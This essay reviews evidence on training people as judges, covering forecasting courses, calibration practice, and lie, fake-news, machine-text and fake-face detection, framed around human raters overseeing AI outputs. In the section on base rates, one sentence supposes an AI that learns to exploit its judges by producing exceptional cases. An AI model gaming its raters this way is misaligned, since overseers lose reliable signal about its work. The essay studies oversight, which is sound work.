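Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. This excludes people who were hardly trying, but it can also undo the randomisation. Suppose some half-hearted forecasters learn from the training that the job is harder than they thought, and give up. The trained people who remain will then be keener than the untrained ones, and will look better even if they learned nothing. There is some sign of this in year 1, when trained people attempted fewer questions. The experimental groups started that year with an average of 177 people, but the analysis included 152 untrained people and only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups.

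The 30-question minimum probably doesn't explain the whole result, however. Mellers and colleagues analysed nearly all of the 1,593 people whom the project randomised in year 1, whether or not they reached it, and still found a clear benefit. In year 2, about as many trained as untrained people reached the minimum, and the gain was the largest of the four years.

Hauenstein and colleagues went much further in their criticism. They built a statistical model that separated forecasting ability from two tactics, picking favourable questions and answering late, when more is known. In their model, both training and teamwork made people's underlying ability worse. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, members of the project reply that choosing questions and timing answers well are part of the skill. That is reasonable for forecasters, and in year 3 the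 module openly taught people to select the right questions. But the defence is poor if the aim is to train overseers, because a rater usually has to judge whatever answers come up and cannot wait a month to see whether the code worked.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks again at newcomers from each of the tournament's last three years who had written explanations of their forecasts. A language model scored the explanations for dozens of habits of reasoning. The 214 trained people wrote longer explanations than the 199 untrained people and used more facts and statistics, as the module had taught them to. But they were no more accurate, which is the most worrying result for the project. The difference in accuracy was 0.01 standard deviations, and with this many people, the true difference is unlikely to be above about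 0.2.

Newcomers allow a cleaner comparison than veterans, who had chosen to return after a year with or without training. Chang and colleagues' own figures for newcomers are more favorable to training but don't settle the matter. Trained newcomers were ahead by 10%, 3% and 7% in years 2 to 4, but none of these leads was statistically significant on its own. The two analyses include different people, and Karvetski and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions and left out year 1, when everyone was new and the sample was largest. The evidence that the training works is therefore good for the first year but fairly weak for people who joined later.

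Karvetski and colleagues also examined how people in the tournament rated the quality of each explanation. The ratings correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the forecast (0.07) but strongly with the length of the explanation (0.62), even though longer explanations did not go with more accurate forecasts. Someone who judged the course by its graduates' explanations might easily have overestimated how well it worked.

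### Which lessons helped

In year 4, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used in a forecast. Chang and colleagues compared the standardised scores (lower is better) of forecasts with different boxes ticked.

| Principle or group | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
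| Powerful players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Review of past forecasts (post-mortem) | 88 | 1.04 |
| Trained, no principle ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained | 6,622 | 0.49 |

When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better forecasts. The political principles as a group made no difference, even after the researchers excluded "other perspectives", which was associated with worse forecasts.

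These scores are not enough reason for a course to teach only comparison classes, because nobody randomly assigned forecasters to use one principle and not another. Reviewing past forecasts hardly makes people worse at forecasting, yet the row for post-mortems shows bad scores. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually review a forecast after it has gone wrong. The scores for comparison classes could be misleadingly good, because the people who look up a base rate may be the more numerate ones, who would have forecast well anyway. Chang and colleagues also treated every explanation as independent, although many came from the same people, so their tests make the differences look more certain than they are.

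Base rates can also mislead. One question in year 1 asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without incident. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Even a good rule sometimes fails, so one question is not a reason to reject base rates. But they are least useful for exceptional cases, and an AI that learns to exploit its judges may produce many such cases.

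Experience without training did little to improve forecasters' scores. In year 2, untrained forecasters who had already taken part for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In year 3, the untrained veterans did slightly worse than the untrained newcomers (0.36 against 0.33). The veterans had made dozens of forecasts and seen their scores without becoming better than beginners, so companies should not assume that raters, who usually get much less feedback, improve just by rating.

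### Teams and superforecasters

The project tried two other ways to improve forecasts. It randomly assigned some people to teams, whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, it also put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in five elite teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues give average scores for year 2 at three points during the time a question was open.

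| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped about twice as much as training, or more, and training helped people in teams less than people working alone. Perhaps teammates catch many of the mistakes covered in the module. If so, training is most useful to people who judge alone.

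Superforecasters did far better than everyone else. They did not slip back the next year, although one year's winners normally would because some of them were lucky. Selection can't explain all of their lead, because they also worked with other excellent forecasters and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project did not leave any group of top performers to work alone, so nobody can say how much of the lead came from talent and how much from the new teams and the extra work.

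Later research supports selection. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, and found that intelligence tests predict it before a person has made any forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared systems for collecting forecasts and found that small, select crowds had the advantage in all of them. Selection is therefore at least as promising as training for anyone looking for superjudges of AI. But to identify the best judges by their record, a company would first have to score them on many outputs whose quality it already knew.

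### How far the skill carried

The questions were new every year, so the forecasters cannot have succeeded by remembering answers. Their skill transferred to new questions, but these were of the same kind as the old ones. Forecasters always estimated the probability of a public event by a fixed date, and each question ended with a clear outcome and a score. They could also reread the module during the year, so the experiment did not test how well they would have done without reminders.

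A later trial extended the result to other people and subjects. It ran from April to November 2019 as part of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and covered flu cases, earthquakes and the price of petrol in Nairobi as well as politics. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 547 online workers to half an hour of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. The trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, a gain about as large as in the Good Judgment Project's best year. Because both groups had something to read, extra attention to the trained group is less likely to explain the difference here. The training worked better as an animated cartoon than as a static one. The paper reports these results very briefly, and the task was still to put probabilities on events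 whose outcomes would soon be known.

Even two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Most of the questions they answered were about current facts, however, so this was closer to calibration practice on quiz questions than to forecasting.

Nobody in these trials judged the work of an AI, and the lesson about comparison classes may only partly apply to that task. An overseer who knows that a model fails at 30% of long programming tasks and 5% of short ones can decide which programs to check most carefully. But raters often compare two answers from the same model to the same question. Both answers belong to the same comparison class, so the rater can't use the base rate to pick the better one and has to find the flaw instead.

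### Training compared with an AI assistant

Help from a language model may now improve forecasters' accuracy more than training does. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One version of the assistant was designed to give the advice of a superforecaster, and another was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. The first two assistants each improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group, compared with the 6% to 12% that Chang and colleagues found for training.

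The comparison is rough because it used only six questions, and one of them had a large effect on the result. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The experiment also measured how well people forecast with an assistant, not whether they learned from it. In Benjamin and colleagues' trial, some randomly chosen forecasters could see predictions from simple statistical models, which improved the accuracy of skilled forecasters but not of average ones.

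The bad assistant's help is surprising, because it made the mistakes that the Good Judgment Project had trained people to avoid. People may have used its facts and ignored its probabilities, or its advice may have been better than its instructions called for. Either way, an assistant can raise people's scores without teaching them to judge, and an overseer who relies on one still needs a way to notice when it is wrong.

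## Training people to know how sure they should be

Even good overseers get some judgements wrong. Their mistakes do less harm if they know which judgements are likely to be wrong, because a company can then send those to a second person. Calibration practice tries to teach this by having trainees answer a question, state how likely their answer is to be right, see their score, and repeat. A trainee might find that only 70% of the answers they were 90% sure of were right, and say 70% the next time they feel equally sure.

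Some training questions have two possible answers, so a pure guess has a 50% chance of being right. Others ask trainees for a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, such as the earliest and latest years in which Shakespeare could have been born. Most people start out overconfident. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments and forecasts*, a post by a staff member of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mentions Harvard business students whose ranges should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it 41% of the time before feedback and 23% afterwards.

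In *Stay calibrated*, the Behavioural Insights Team (2025) describes calibration as trainable, like physical fitness, which people build through habit and repetition. Fitness gained in one activity helps with others, but it is much less clear that calibration gained on quiz questions carries over to other tasks.

### Eleven sessions of questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, write that after each session, the trainees saw a graph comparing their stated confidence with how often they had been right, and discussed it with the experimenter for five to ten minutes.

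Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. People seem to have quickly learned a correction rather than slowly built up a skill. The correction carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the people seemed well calibrated on some tasks before any training.

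The gain may have lasted for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 trainees three to twelve months later on 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight experts on calibration, including themselves.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
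|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | +6 | −3 | −7 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the smallest calibration error. When trainees said they were certain, they were wrong 4% of the time, compared with 15% for untrained people. All eight experts were underconfident because they knew that people tend to be overconfident and had overcorrected.

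The training looks less effective in the last row, where the trained group's sensitivity was no better than the untrained group's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy half, which people got right 81% of the time, and a hard half, which they got right 58% of the time. Sensitivity is the difference in a person's average confidence between the two halves, divided by the difference in their accuracy. A sensitivity of 0.30 means that confidence rises by only three percentage points when accuracy rises by ten.

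Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suspected that the trainees had been lucky. The training questions were about as hard as the test questions, with roughly two-thirds answered correctly both times, so the level of confidence the trainees had learned happened to suit the test. It might not have suited an easier or harder one. The experts' higher sensitivity suggests that people can do better, but the experts also knew more of the answers, and nobody had tested them before they began studying calibration.

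### Feedback on confidence and lessons in the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and resolution need different kinds of training. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two sets of 100 slides, one group got a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of individual advice, a second had a half-hour lesson on the features of each period, and a third did an unrelated task. The table gives the results on the harder half of the slides, before and after training.

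| | Right answers | Overconfidence, in points | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lesson | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback made students less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. The lesson helped them tell the periods apart but didn't make them less overconfident. On the easier slides, it raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11, because students' confidence grew faster than their knowledge. Stone and Opel think the lesson presented the features of each period as firmer rules than they were, so students expected to get nearly everything right.

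The feedback group improved mainly by avoiding extreme answers, as the experimenter had advised. Most of their later probabilities were between 30% and 70%, which left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides. Their advantage over the untrained group was barely significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones. Only the lesson improved the Brier score significantly more than no training did, and only on the hard slides.

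The lesson is the more useful model for a company that wants better verdicts from its raters. But a course that teaches raters some chemistry and never shows them their scores could leave them too sure of what they have learned. The forecasting course in the Good Judgment Project improved both calibration and resolution, perhaps because it taught a method for making estimates rather than only telling people how overconfident they were.

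### Hubbard's half-day workshops

Douglas Hubbard, whose company sells calibration training, makes the strongest claims for it. The Open Philanthropy post quotes a 2016 book in which Hubbard and Seiersen report on well over 1,000 people who took half-day workshops. By the fifth exercise, 80% were "ideally calibrated", another 10% had improved significantly, and the other 10% had not improved. The post's author took a short version of the course and saw two newcomers go from gross overconfidence to perfect scores.

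However, perfect scores on short tests are weak evidence. Hubbard's online course tells trainees that they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their 20 ranges contain the truth. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still get 14 or more right on about three tests in five. A trainee could also get the ideal score of 18 without knowing anything about the questions, by giving 18 absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones.

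Almost all of this evidence also comes from quiz questions. Hubbard's main reply is a 1997 test in which 16 trained analysts at a technology research firm judged 20 predictions about their industry, such as whether Intel would release a certain chip by June. Their confidence closely matched how often they were right, while 16 of the firm's clients, who had no training, were very overconfident. But the training wasn't assigned at random, and people who analyse an industry for a living may well be better calibrated about it than their clients even without the training.

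The oil company Shell avoided the problem of transfer by training its geologists on their own work. Before the training, fewer than 20% of the sites they gave a 40% chance of oil produced any. Shell gave them old files with the results removed, asked for probabilities, and then told them what the drillers had found. Afterwards, about 30% of the sites they gave a 30% chance produced oil. A company could do the same with old AI outputs whose faults are now known, though the training would leave out any faults that nobody had found.

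*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) independently tested Hubbard's online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours. In one exercise, trainees choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with the probability they gave of being right. Those who prefer the wheel should lower their confidence. Trainees also imagine that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

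The analysts answered questions about the populations of cities before and after the course. They started out overconfident about ranges, and the course greatly reduced this (an effect of 1.17 standard deviations). But they were underconfident about true-or-false statements, and the course made this worse (0.37). People who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mostly made analysts less confident, whether or not they had been too confident before.

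Averaging the two tasks would have hidden this. Average overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the analysts were still overconfident about ranges and more underconfident than before about statements, and the two errors almost cancelled out. The study had no control group, and most analysts took the second test within days of the course. But practice at the test is unlikely to explain why they got worse at one of the tasks.

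A trial of football forecasts was more encouraging. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly improved both calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they compared students matched on their characteristics, which is less reliable than directly comparing randomly assigned groups.

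### A visual task, a memory task and two confounds

In the experiments so far, trainees could do well just by lowering their confidence. *Domain-general enhancements of metacognitive ability through adaptive training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) used a measure that is harder to improve that way. *Metacognition* is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and here it means being more confident when right than when wrong. People who are good at a task usually find this easier, so psychologists adjust for skill. They calculate meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and divide it by d′, the person's discernment on the task itself, to get *metacognitive efficiency*. A score of 1 means the person's confidence is as informative as their skill allows.

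People made hundreds of quick visual judgements and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 4. Over eight training sessions, 29 people earned more money the better their confidence matched their accuracy, and 32 earned money for accuracy alone. Both groups took tests before and after the training. The group rewarded for matching confidence to accuracy improved in both Brier score and metacognitive efficiency, and its improvement in calibration carried over to pictures it had not practised on and to a memory test. If this were right, a few hours of practice could teach people to notice their own mistakes in quite different work.

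But *Metacognitive Improvement* (Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues, 2022) found that the improvement in efficiency appeared suddenly at the start of training, and that later sessions added nothing significant. In the trained group, confidence had already jumped in the first five judgements of the first training session, although participants received scores only after every 27 judgements. Either of two changes between the test and the training could have caused the jump.

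One difference was that the training sessions paid a bonus for good confidence ratings and the first test did not. Earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward makes people report more confidence, regardless of how accurate they are.

The meaning of the numbers also changed. In the first test, a rating of 1 meant very low confidence, so people who were only guessing would choose it. In training, the instructions for the paid group redefined 1 as being certain they had made a mistake. People rarely feel certain of that, so someone who was guessing now had to choose a 2 or a 3. Ratings would go up on the first day even if nobody had learned anything about their own accuracy.

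A shift toward higher ratings can be mistaken for better self-knowledge. Using all four ratings requires keeping three boundaries steady, such as the one between "low" and "high", and any inconsistency makes the ratings a worse guide to accuracy. Someone who uses only the top two has one boundary to keep steady, so their ratings may follow accuracy more closely, which would raise measured efficiency. The redefinition could also make Brier scores appear to improve. If a scorer reads the early ratings on the later scale, every guess marked 1 counts as certainty of being wrong, which can make the early scores worse.

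In a preregistered repeat of the experiment, Rouy and colleagues paid people in all ten sessions and kept the meaning of the scale the same throughout. Efficiency did not improve compared with the original control group. The data were about six times as likely if training did nothing as if it worked, which by the usual convention is moderate evidence that it did nothing. Payment seems a likelier explanation for the original result than the change in the scale, because people in the new experiment were about as confident as the original trained group even though their scale never changed.

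The replication has weaknesses too. It had no new control group, and only 18 people remained in the analysis after dropouts, technical faults and other exclusions. Its first session, which served as the baseline, also included feedback. If people learn almost everything from their first feedback, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees did, some of the learning may have happened in that session. Even so, nine more sessions made no detectable difference, so the original result is not good evidence that training improves self-knowledge or that the improvement spreads.

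### One ability or several

Training in one subject is more likely to carry over to others if people use the same ability to judge their accuracy in all of them. Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generality in Metacognitive Ability*, tested people on visual perception, memory and two kinds of general knowledge (nutrition and global economics). People who judged their own accuracy well on one task tended to do so on others. The tasks shared up to 15–20% of the variation between people in this ability, a correlation of about 0.4.

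There seems to be some general ability, but most of the variation was not shared between tasks. The correlation was weakest between nutrition and economics, although Lund and colleagues had matched these two tasks for difficulty and format. This is a problem for raters, who may judge a diet plan and an essay on trade on the same day. Even a strong correlation would not show that training on one task carries over to another, just as fast runners tend to be good at jumping but may not get faster by practising the high jump.

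Poor measurement may partly explain the weak links. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures and found that most gave people rather different scores when they took the test again. Many of the measures also depended strongly on how well people did the task. A company that used one test to pick its most self-aware raters might therefore pick different people if it repeated the test a week later.

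### What raters gain from lower confidence

Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure. After a course, the rater always claims to be 70% sure. The rater is now perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.21. But they still pick the same answers, so a model trained on these choices learns the same mistakes.

The lower figure still helps a manager decide how many people should check each answer. But the manager can get it without a course, by scoring the rater against known answers and then treating the rater's 90% as 70%.

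The correction may also stop working when the material changes. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time and report 80% confidence on average. A new model then makes subtler mistakes, and the raters' accuracy drops to 60%. If they are as insensitive to difficulty as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, their confidence drops by only 6 points, to 74%, leaving them overconfident by 14 points, and nobody would notice without known answers to check against.

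Two years after the training experiments, Kadane and Lichtenstein wrote in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They argued that people who never learn the outcomes can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events they judge as independent. AI outputs are often not independent. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers that all depend on one disputed fact, and a rater sensibly gives each an 80% chance of being right. Either all ten are right or all ten are wrong, so the rater will look miscalibrated either way, and raising or lowering their confidence in general would not fix it.

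## Training people to spot lies, false news and machine-made text and faces

Courses in spotting lies and fakes are meant to change people's answers, whereas calibration courses mostly change how sure people are of them. The trainee looks at a statement, a headline, an essay or a face and decides whether to accept it, much as an overseer does with an AI's output. Because the experimenters know which items are genuine, they can check whether a course improved discernment or only shifted response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject items. Many of them did not check, and one popular kind of training looks much weaker now that other researchers have.

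### Lies

Untrained people are barely better than chance at telling lies from truth. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 206 studies in which people were right about 53% of the time. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Police officers and other professionals did no better.

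Hauch and colleagues combined 30 experiments, with 3,614 people in all, that compared people trained to spot lies with untrained people. Most were students, and they typically judged about 20 short statements on video. Training improved accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, which makes a typical trainee more accurate than about 63% of untrained people. Effects ranged from −0.67 to 1.42, and averaged 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones.

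Only 11 of the experiments reported lies and truths separately. In those, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 but the recognition of truths by only 0.06, which could be due to chance. The result also depended on what people were taught to look for.

| | Effect on detecting lies | Effect on recognising truths |
|---|---|---|
| Courses on signs of lying (6 studies) | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Courses on signs of truth (4 studies) | 0.25 | 0.78 |

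People mainly got better at finding whatever they had been told to find, which suggests a shift in response bias. Experiments with sham training show how easily this happens. Masip and colleagues taught one group useless signs of lying and another group useless signs of truth. The first group then called more statements lies, and the second called more of them true.

But a shift in bias can hardly explain the gain in overall accuracy. In most of these experiments half the statements were lies, so people who become more suspicious catch more lies but also reject more truths. If untrained people lost their tendency to believe others and learned nothing else, their accuracy would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, according to signal detection theory. Extra effort probably doesn't explain the gain either. In five experiments with sham training or false feedback, accuracy improved by an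 average of 0.15, which was not significant, and by only 0.03 when one unusual result was excluded. So lie-detection training seems to improve discernment a little.

How much training helps people spot lies depends on which cues they learn. Courses on what people say improved accuracy the most (an effect size of 0.65). True accounts tend to have more detail and a more logical structure, and truthful people more often correct themselves or admit that they have forgotten something. Courses on body language and tone of voice had an effect of only 0.28, because these cues are barely related to lying. Some courses taught people that liars show more of a behaviour when they actually show less of it. Telling people whether each of their judgements was right, without teaching cues, had an effect of 0.19.

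One well-known course teaches people to notice micro-expressions, emotions that show on a face for a fraction of a second. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, randomly assigned 90 people to this course, a sham course or no training. Those who took the real course did not outperform the others. But each person judged only five videos, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

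### A game about making fake news

In *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played, players learn how fake news works by making some. They run a fake news site for about 15 minutes and win followers with six techniques:

- impersonating people through fake accounts
- using emotional language
- setting groups against each other
- spreading conspiracy theories
- discrediting opponents
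- trolling, which means provoking outrage for attention

The designers compare this to vaccination, because players meet a weak dose of manipulation and are supposed to resist stronger doses later.

To test the game, researchers usually ask people to rate the reliability of several tweets from 1 to 7 before and after playing. One false tweet accuses a small group of rich bankers of manipulating the price of Bitcoin. Players typically rate the false tweets as less reliable after the game. Researchers took this as evidence that the game works, but the ratings would also fall if players now distrusted everything.

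Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) tested this possibility in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, which reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Because participants rated headlines on a seven-point scale, the researchers could calculate hits and false alarms at every possible cut-off between "true" and "false" and plot them as a receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under the curve measures discernment. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. If a player takes one point off every rating, the area stays the same, as long as no rating was already at the bottom of the scale.

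When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players warier of all news but no better at telling true from false. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists the changes in each *Bad News* experiment. The table gives some of them, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People | Change in discernment | Shift towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
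| First evaluation, 2019 | about 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Online trial, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Online trial, 2021 | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| Second online trial, 2021 | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Online players, 2022 | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Indian universities, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

All the shifts towards "false" were statistically significant, but discernment improved significantly only in the first and last rows, and both improvements have other possible explanations. In the first evaluation, the true headlines had been so widely reported that people already rated them near the top of the scale, which left little room for distrust to show. In India, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

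Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian experiment with 150 people and gave half of them the two sets of headlines in the opposite order. The average area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Players did not become significantly warier this time. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and each test had only two true headlines and six false ones.

Better evidence comes from *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* (2023), in which four teams repeated an earlier trial using more true tweets. All four found that the game reduced belief in false tweets and reduced belief in true ones by the same or almost the same amount.

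The game may fail because some of the techniques it teaches also appear in real news. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable outlets, which found that 52% evoked negative feelings. A player who has learned to distrust emotional headlines will reject many of these along with the false ones.

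### Feedback instead of warnings

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the two researchers who first evaluated *Bad News*, accepted that the game might make people too sceptical. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, they tested feedback as a remedy. In their first experiment, 191 people rated 12 tweets, played the game and rated 12 new ones. A randomly chosen half learned after each new tweet whether it was real, which technique it used and whether their rating was right. A week later, everyone rated the original tweets again without feedback.

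Compared with people who only played the game, those who also got feedback lowered their ratings of false tweets by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real ones by 1.03. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings, so it cannot explain this result.

The improvement may only mean that people learned to give more extreme ratings, because only ratings near the ends of the scale earned praise. Someone who used to rate false tweets 3 and real ones 5 could have switched to 1 and 7, tripling the gap without getting any better at telling them apart. Leder and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 321 people, in which one version of the feedback showed only whether a rating was right or wrong. Feedback still improved people's judgements a week later. The main weakness of both experiments is that each set of 12 tweets contained only three real ones.

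The benefit was much smaller when Leder and colleagues added feedback to the public versions of the games, where they could not assign players at random. In a comparison involving 2,558 *Bad News* players, Seabrooke and colleagues calculate that discernment improved by only 0.06 standard deviations with feedback. The shift towards "false" was 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without it. Among 882 players of a later version, discernment improved by 0.19 and players became slightly more trusting. Seabrooke and colleagues call such gains negligible, which is fair for 0.06 but a little harsh for 0.19, since 0.2 usually counts as a small effect. In the public games, feedback seems to have reduced the suspicion the game causes more than it improved discernment.

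If feedback is what helps, people may not need the game. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026) had trainees study 32 headlines labelled true or false, then classify another 32 with immediate feedback on each answer. The training included no game about manipulation and no advice on what to look for. Psychologists call this *inductive learning*, because people work out the difference between two categories from examples.

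In the first experiment, 104 trained and 110 untrained Americans rated 30 new headlines. The area under the curve was 0.75 for trained people and 0.70 for untrained people, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak, and trained people were also warier of headlines in general. The researchers had planned to assign people at random but instead recruited one group a day after the other.

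In the second experiment, with 483 people, trainees could earn badges for good performance, and training helped less than in the first. The practice headlines got harder as training went on, so Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspected that the badges had discouraged trainees by drawing attention to their falling scores. In a third experiment, with 438 people, they put the hardest headlines first and found strong evidence of a benefit. The change in order may explain the difference, but the researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the second experiment's disappointing result.

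### Machine-made text

Early attempts to train people to recognise machine-made text had little success. Untrained people could not tell the output of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, from human writing. Clark and colleagues, in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), tried three kinds of short training on three kinds of text, and accuracy rose only to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. They tested only brief training on one early model, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, still cites their figure as evidence that training does not make people good at the task. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) mentions teachers of English as a second language who improved from 61% to 67% at recognising AI-written essays after a little exposure and self-training.

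Feedback on many examples seems to help here too. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts in many genres, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and asked them which was which. Participants began with wrong ideas about machine-made text, including how rigid its style is and how easy it is to read. With immediate feedback, they learned to tell the texts apart and to judge their own ability more accurately.

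Every pair in this test contains exactly one machine-made text, so people can't raise their scores just by being more suspicious. They must have become better at telling the two kinds of text apart. But comparing two texts is easier than judging one, and a teacher who suspects a single essay has nothing to compare it with. All the machine-made texts also came from GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show whether people learned to recognise AI writing in general or only that model's writing.

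The most impressive human detectors had no formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or machine-made. The machine-made ones came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and some had been disguised by paraphrasing or rewriting to sound more human. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, which beat most of the detection software tested. The five relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features.

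The five made only one error in 300 when their judgments were combined by majority vote. If they judged independently, each would need to be right only about 93% of the time for the group to do this well. Even 93% is far better than anyone achieved in the training experiments. The result does not prove that using chatbots made them good at this, because people who write a lot may already notice more about style. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* mentions another experiment in which people with experience of machine-made text did no better than people without it.

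Seeing more AI writing is probably not enough to make people better at recognising it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes research by Chein and colleagues in which people who saw more mixed human and AI content online were no better at telling the two apart. One likely reason is that nobody tells them which is which. People who write with a chatbot, by contrast, always know which sentences it wrote, so every session gives them labelled examples.

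### Five minutes of training on faces

People can do worse than chance at recognising AI-generated faces, because some of these faces look more real to them than photographs do. The generated faces tend to be close to average, which makes them seem familiar. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five minutes of training would help. It compared ordinary people with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

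The training had three steps.

1. Trainees saw six fake faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly.
2. They judged ten practice faces and learned after each one whether they were right.
3. They looked at the six faulty faces again.

The test used 80 photographs and 80 new fakes from StyleGAN3, an image generator. A separate group took the test without training. A positive c here means that people were reluctant to call a face fake.

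| | Fakes flagged | d′ (discernment) | c (response bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained (61 people) | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Ordinary, trained (70) | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained (63) | 41% | 0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained (76) | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

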